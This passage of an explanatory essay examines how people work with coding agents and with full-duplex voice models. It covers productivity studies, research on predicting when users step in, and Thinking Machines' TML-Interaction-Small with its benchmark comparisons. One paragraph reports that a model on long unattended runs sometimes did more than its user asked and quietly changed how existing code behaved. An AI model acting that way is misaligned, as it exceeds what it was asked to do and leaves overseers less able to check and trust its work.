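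The companies completed only slightly more tasks, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. The study assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in similar ways, and its data end in March 2026. Its results nevertheless fit the maintainers' verdicts, because code that passes its tests can still leave a reviewer with a lot to do.

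### "Hands-on-keyboard" use

In April 2026, Anthropic described how its staff worked with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The account is in the model's system card, which covers its abilities, behaviour and risks. Testers could give the model an engineering goal and leave it for many hours to investigate, write and test code, and report back. Anthropic found that "the benefits of the model were less clear" when people used it in an interactive "hands-on-keyboard" way. Some users thought it was too slow.

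Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* quotes this passage, without naming the model, to argue that AI companies have not designed their models and interfaces so that people can stay involved. Thinking Machines has since built its own model for continuous exchange with a user.

The passage is weak evidence for that argument because it comes from a part of the system card that Anthropic calls illustrative, and it includes no measurements. A slow model would also frustrate developers working alongside it, however it was trained. If each reply takes four minutes and the developer needs one minute to read and answer it, the developer spends 80% of the session waiting. A developer who hands over the whole task can do other work in that time.

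Long runs also had drawbacks. The model's mistakes were subtler than those of earlier models and took longer to find. It sometimes did more than its user had asked, or made hard-to-spot changes to how existing code behaved. Its notes tended to be terse and to refer to details a reader would not know, although instructions could correct this. A model that seldom had to explain itself to anyone in training might well write such notes, but Anthropic does not say what caused them. Several engineers said that progress now depended less on the model than on their own ability to check its work and steer it.

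Most people were not leaving agents alone for hours early in the year. The weblog Ftrain quotes a study Anthropic published in February, which found that only one in a thousand turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted longer than about 42 minutes. A turn is a stretch of work before the agent stops. Turns are short partly because Claude pauses to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) adds that 73% of agents' tool actions had some form of human involvement. Anthropic also conceded that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

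### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent could better choose when to ask its user for input if it knew when the user was about to take over. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict this in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Their agents used websites instead of writing code, but coding agents face the same choice between continuing and asking.

Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operated a web browser. The researchers set 10 of the tasks, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and participants chose the others. Participants could pause the agent at any step, take over and then hand control back. The recordings contain more than 4,200 actions.

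People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck or reached a page that was too complicated for it. They also did so when they had left something out of their request. Some had asked for toothpaste, for example, and only realised they cared about the brand when they saw the agent choosing a different one. Asking them about it at the start might not have revealed this, because they had not yet thought about it.

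People also differed in when and how much they intervened. Some hardly ever did, and some waited until late and then finished the task themselves. Others took turns with the agent throughout, or made short corrections early on and handed control back.

Huq and colleagues fine-tuned language models on these recordings. At each step, a model saw the current page, the history and the agent's next planned action, and it had to choose between asking the user and continuing. People intervened at only about one step in eight, so a model that never asked would have been right 87.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also scored timing:

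score = σ(c − 0.2 × sum of d²) / σ(1), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here c is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step and 0 otherwise, and d is how many steps too early each false alarm came. A perfect prediction scores 1. Adding one false alarm two steps early lowers the score to 0.75, and a false alarm three steps early lowers it to 0.42. A model that never asks scores 0.68, so some badly timed questions score worse than never asking. That suits a user who hates interruptions, but not one whose agent is about to make a mistake such as buying the wrong ticket.

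The trained models predicted interventions 61.4% to 63.4% better than the same models without the training. When Huq and colleagues built the trained models into working agents and tried them with people, users rated the agents 36.8% more useful. This is encouraging because real users took part, but a usefulness rating doesn't show that people finished more tasks or finished them sooner. The researchers also left people who rarely intervened out of the training and test data, and these users may most need an agent to check with them.

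The method learns when people actually intervene, which may differ from when they should. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives an example from robotics. A model that predicted an intervention whenever the robot's action looked poor was right 11% of the time, little better than the 8% for random guesses. A model that predicted one when the robot had recently made little progress did best. If programmers behave similarly, they will interrupt an agent that is stuck but not one that is making steady progress on the wrong thing. An agent trained to predict their interventions would then learn not to ask in the second case, when a question would be most useful.

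### Sharing the work or handing it over

One response to these problems is to train agents for shared work, using simulated users, people's live reactions or records of their interventions. Another is to accept that models learn best alone, let them work alone, and have people specify the task and review the result. One of Anthropic's testers described the second approach as "describe the task spec and how to verify progress, and come back later".

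Handing work over to an agent has several advantages. It uses the skills that companies can train on millions of attempts, and it lets one developer supervise several agents. It also avoids much of the difficulty of working with people, because a model that works alone for six hours does not need to anticipate what somebody will do in the next five seconds. The written goal partly replaces practice with a partner, much as the document of Hanabi conventions did for Chirra and colleagues' programs.

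But the developer and the agent still have to coordinate, and they have fewer chances to do it. The first comes when the developer states the goal. Suppose the instructions leave 20 choices open, and the agent makes each one as the developer would have wished 95% of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. If the instructions settle ten of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. But writing such instructions takes time, and the toothpaste buyers could not have written theirs in full.

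Then somebody has to decide when to interrupt. Asking is worthwhile if

chance of a wrong guess × cost of correcting it later > cost of the interruption

Developers lose less time to an agent's questions when the agent asks them together. If a developer needs ten minutes to get back into a task and one minute to answer a question, five separate questions take 55 minutes and five asked together take 15. An agent that works alone should therefore collect its questions and ask them early, except where a mistake would be hard to undo. Rewarding an agent for passing tests does not teach it to do this, because no one is there to answer its questions during training.

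Checking the agents' code is likely to be the hardest part of working with them. A team with 200 working hours a week that spends four hours writing each change and one hour reviewing it completes 200/5 = 40 changes a week. If agents halve the time people spend writing, but reviews take two hours because the code is less familiar, the team completes 200/4 = 50 changes, a gain of 25%. If reviews take three hours, it completes 40 again. The companies Chen and Stratton studied seem to have lost part of their gain to longer reviews.

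Working alongside an agent can make its code easier to check, because a developer who has followed the work already knows why the code looks as it does. The developer can also catch mistakes before the agent builds on them. But this takes the developer's attention throughout, and much of that time is wasted if the model is slow.

None of these studies compared handing a task to an agent with working alongside it, using the same developers and the same agent, so the choice has to rest on the type of task. Handing the task over seems better when a program can measure success, as when METR's task was to make a script run faster. Shared work has a clearer advantage when people find out what they want by seeing it, as they often do in design. A fair comparison would count all the human time each approach takes, including reviews and later repairs.

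Even an agent meant to work alone would gain from some training that involves people, because a reviewer has to accept its code. Maintainers' decisions could be used to reward code that is easy to understand and fits the project. But METR's four maintainers made 296 such decisions about AI-written changes, and Inkling's training used about 100,000 times as many attempts. To use reviews on that scale, a developer would need a model of the reviewer, which would again be a substitute for a person.

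## A model built for continuous exchange with its user

A developer who works with a coding agent spends much of the time waiting for it. In May 2026, Thinking Machines previewed TML-Interaction-Small, a model that listens, watches and speaks at the same time, so neither the user nor the model has to wait for the other to finish.

### The case against taking turns

Thinking Machines argues that people drop out of work with AI, even when the work still needs them, because the interface gives them no way to take part. A turn-based model receives no information about what the user is doing while they type or speak. It also receives nothing while it writes its reply, unless somebody interrupts. The company compares this to settling a serious disagreement by email instead of in person.

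Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) also argues that AI can do well alone in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. A chef inventing a dish, by contrast, relies on know-how that outsiders can't easily see and that changes with every attempt. The chef can convey little of it to an AI through what the company calls "a small text box and a long wait".

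Some people in Huq and colleagues' study discovered that they wanted a certain toothpaste only by watching the agent shop, which fits this account. But some people hand over a task because they want to do something else, and a better interface would not keep them involved. The system-card remark that the company cites as evidence was also partly about how slow a model was.

### Five exchanges a second

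Most commercial voice assistants rely on a voice-activity detector, a separate program that judges when the user has started or stopped speaking. TML-Interaction-Small does without one. It takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats this five times a second. The pieces form a single sequence:

input 1, output 1, input 2, output 2, input 3, …

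Silence counts as output, so at every step the model either speaks or stays quiet. It can translate while the user is still talking, or speak up when something changes on camera. A ten-minute conversation contains 3,000 of these steps. Thinking Machines says very long sessions still need careful handling because the context grows quickly.

TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion weights but uses only 12 billion for each token. The company's larger models are still too slow for live conversation. Because TML-Interaction-Small must respond quickly, it can't reason at length, so it passes harder work to a second model in the background, along with the full conversation so far. Meanwhile, it keeps talking with the user and brings in the results when they arrive.

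In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, Goedecke points out that smaller systems such as Moshi could already listen and speak at once, and considers the model's size and use of video the real advances. Goedecke also wonders whether the fast model will pass on the right tasks, and how often it will have to correct what it has just said when the better answer arrives.

### One interruption, two systems

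Suppose an assistant is reading out a recipe for six when the user takes 1.6 seconds to say, "Wait, there are only two of us." In the turn-based system, the detector marks the user's turn as finished after half a second of silence, and the model takes another 0.6 seconds to start its reply. These timings are invented, but the total delay of 1.1 seconds is close to the 1.18 seconds that Thinking Machines measured for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at its lowest reasoning setting.

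| Seconds after the user starts | Turn-based system | Continuous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The detector registers a voice and stops the recipe | The model receives the start of "Wait" and can go quiet |
| 1.6 | The user finishes, and the detector waits for silence | The model has received nearly the whole sentence |
| 2.0 | The detector is still waiting | The model starts giving quantities for two |
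| 2.1 | The model receives the sentence | The model continues |
| 2.7 | The model starts its reply | The model continues |

How the system responds when the user only says "mm-hm" matters more than the 0.7 seconds saved. A simple detector registers a voice and stops the recipe, while the continuous model receives the sound itself, along with everything said before, and can carry on reading.

The difference is greater when the user says nothing. If a user asks a turn-based assistant to count push-ups, it may agree and then stay silent because it is waiting for the user to speak again.

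### Where the model leads and where it trails

The table shows Thinking Machines' own comparison. Some of the rivals' best scores come from settings that let them reason for longer before answering.

| Test | What it measures | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench 1 | Delay before a reply | 0.40 s | 0.57 s |
| FD-bench 1.5 | Reactions to overlapping speech | 77.8 | 54.3 |
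| FD-bench 3 | Success at spoken tasks with tools | 68.0% | 58.0% |
| QIVD | Spoken questions about video | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Following instructions in a long spoken exchange | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| BigBench Audio | Reasoning about spoken questions | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| IFEval | Following written instructions | 89.7% | 95.2% |

The model is clearly ahead on timing but behind on most of the other tests. On video questions, it scored below five of the six rival configurations. Its scores on BigBench Audio and FD-bench 3 depend on the background model. Without the background model, it scored 75.7% on BigBench Audio, below the 81.4% of the older GPT-Realtime-1.5.

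The 0.40 seconds may slightly understate how long the model takes to reply. According to *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026), the official measure counts a reply that starts before the user has finished as a delay of zero. For example, if a fifth of replies started early and the rest took half a second, the average would be 0.40 seconds.

The score of 77.8 is harder to interpret. The test, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), covers four kinds of speech that can overlap with a model's own. A model should respond when the user interrupts it, but carry on when the user says "uh-huh" or talks to someone else, or when a stranger speaks in the background. The table shows how often two commercial systems from that time did the right thing.

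| Overlapping speech | Right reaction | GPT-4o Realtime | Amazon's Nova Sonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts | Respond | 78% | 24% |
| The user says "uh-huh" | Carry on | 70% | 98% |
| The user talks to someone else | Carry on | 2% | 90% |
| A stranger speaks in the background | Carry on | 4% | 98% |
| Plain average | | 38.5% | 77.5% |

Nova Sonic gets nearly the same average as TML-Interaction-Small even though it ignored most interruptions. A model that never stopped talking would average 75%. Thinking Machines says its model does well in all four situations, but its results table gives only the average, without the calculation. If the score is a plain average, 77.8 alone does not show that the model handles interruptions well.

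The same study suggests that removing the detector is not enough. Moshi, which has none, responded to only half of the interruptions. After an "uh-huh", it fell silent or said something irrelevant 92% of the time. Moshi is much smaller, so scale may account for some of the difference.

Thinking Machines also wrote two tests and adapted three more from existing video benchmarks. *Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration*, a summary of the company's post, reports that the model scored 64.7 for speaking at times the user had set and 81.7 for speaking in response to a cue, while GPT-Realtime-2 scored 4.3 and 2.9. These gaps are large, but turn-based systems were never designed for such tasks. The video results were weaker. The model counted repeated exercises to within one only 35.4% of the time, and it scored 33.5 on a test of answering at the right moment, where staying silent would score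 25.

### Users who cannot react

FD-bench 1.5 plays prerecorded speech, which Lin and colleagues generated with a voice synthesiser. The recording stays the same whatever the model does, whereas even the human proxies used for Hanabi respond to their partner's actions. A real person whom the model talks over might speak louder, give up or start again. Sometimes both sides stop, wait and then start again together, like two lever players who keep copying each other. This can't happen with a recording, so the test covers only the model's half of the coordination.

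Thinking Machines reports no study of people completing real work with the model. *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), published eight days after the preview, offers grants of $100,000 for outside research. Suggested topics include independent evaluations in real-world use and ways for people to steer agents during long tasks.

Researchers elsewhere have since produced more tests, but these do not fill the gap either. *Omni-DuplexEval* (2026) uses 660 videos to test whether models can describe events as they happen and give reminders at the right moment, but a video, like a recorded voice, continues in the same way whatever the model says. The models tested struggled to keep their descriptions consistent overall while reacting promptly to each change.

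### Rivals reach users first

Within two months of the preview, OpenAI brought continuous conversation to ChatGPT with GPT-Live. The model replaced a turn-based voice mode that had 150 million weekly users, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026). Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026) reports that GPT-Live can acknowledge users while they speak and slow down on request. In September, OpenAI opened the model to other developers. GPT-Live too can pass harder reasoning to a second model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

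Smaller open projects use the same division of labour. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026) describes a model with about 8 billion weights whose developers say they reached the design independently. On 25 November, the InternLM team, supported by Shanghai AI Laboratory, released Sage-Interaction, a model with 9 billion weights. 杨 (2026) reports in *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction* that it scored 80.73 on FD-bench 1.5 but took 1.29 seconds to reply.

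That result complicates one of Thinking Machines' main claims, that interaction built into a model will improve as the model grows. Sage-Interaction has about a thirtieth of the weights but scores higher on handling overlapping speech. Larger models may still be better at deciding what to say, which this test measures only crudely.

Thinking Machines had planned to release its interaction model widely by the end of 2026. Its next major release, in July, was *Inkling* (2026), a general-purpose model with downloadable weights. Inkling 2 Mini followed in November. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model runs on a laptop and is strong at coding. After Inkling 2 Small came out, the company's website still linked to the May post for its interaction model.

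Another company, humans&, starts from training instead of the interface. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk says investors value the company highly partly because of its founding belief that current methods have made models more competent but fall short of making them collaborate well with people and other AI systems. Its founders include Eric Zelikman, who worked on reinforcement learning at xAI. In March 2026, humans& had no product, so users could not yet test that belief. Microsoft similarly describes today's models as designed for single users and says developers must teach them to take turns, resolve conflicting requests and adapt to a group's norms.

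### A faster channel still needs a partner in training

Continuous exchange lets partners correct each other sooner. Suppose that five seconds into an assistant's one-minute explanation, it becomes clear that the assistant misunderstood the request. A user who can interrupt loses two or three seconds instead of the remaining 55. The assistant can also ask a brief question without stopping work, which makes questions less disruptive and more of them worth asking.

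None of this gives the model a person to practise with. The model chooses its output five times a second, the same rate as in the Overcooked games in Strouse and colleagues' study, so a billion choices with a live user would again take more than six years. A model that has already learned to talk may need far less practice, but every hour of live conversation would still take an hour of someone's time.

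*Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines has not disclosed its training data or methods. The company does say that it used an automatic program to generate long conversations for teaching the model when to refuse harmful requests. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* also describes the fast model and the background model as jointly trained. If that is right, the partner that learned alongside the fast model was another program. *DuplexOmni* (2026) describes a similar two-part system and gives more detail about its training, which used generated dialogues and simulated scenes.

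Recordings of two people talking could also serve as training data, but like other records of people, they don't show how a listener would react to the model. A simulated user could react, but it would have to get the timing and tone right several times a second.

Live conversations could make people's reactions more useful for training. If a user says "no, the other file" two seconds after a mistake, the reaction is clearly about one choice, whereas a Composer user who returns after several hours judges thousands of choices at once. A user's silence would still be as ambiguous as in a text chat.

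Thinking Machines also objects that companies train most AI in a few places and then freeze it, so it learns little from the people it works with. Its answer is Tinker, a service that lets customers train a model's weights on their own knowledge. A firm could use such a service to update a model regularly on its employees' corrections while the employees learned to work with each new version. That would be closer to joint training than a faster conversation with a fixed model, but the firm would first need enough corrections to train on.
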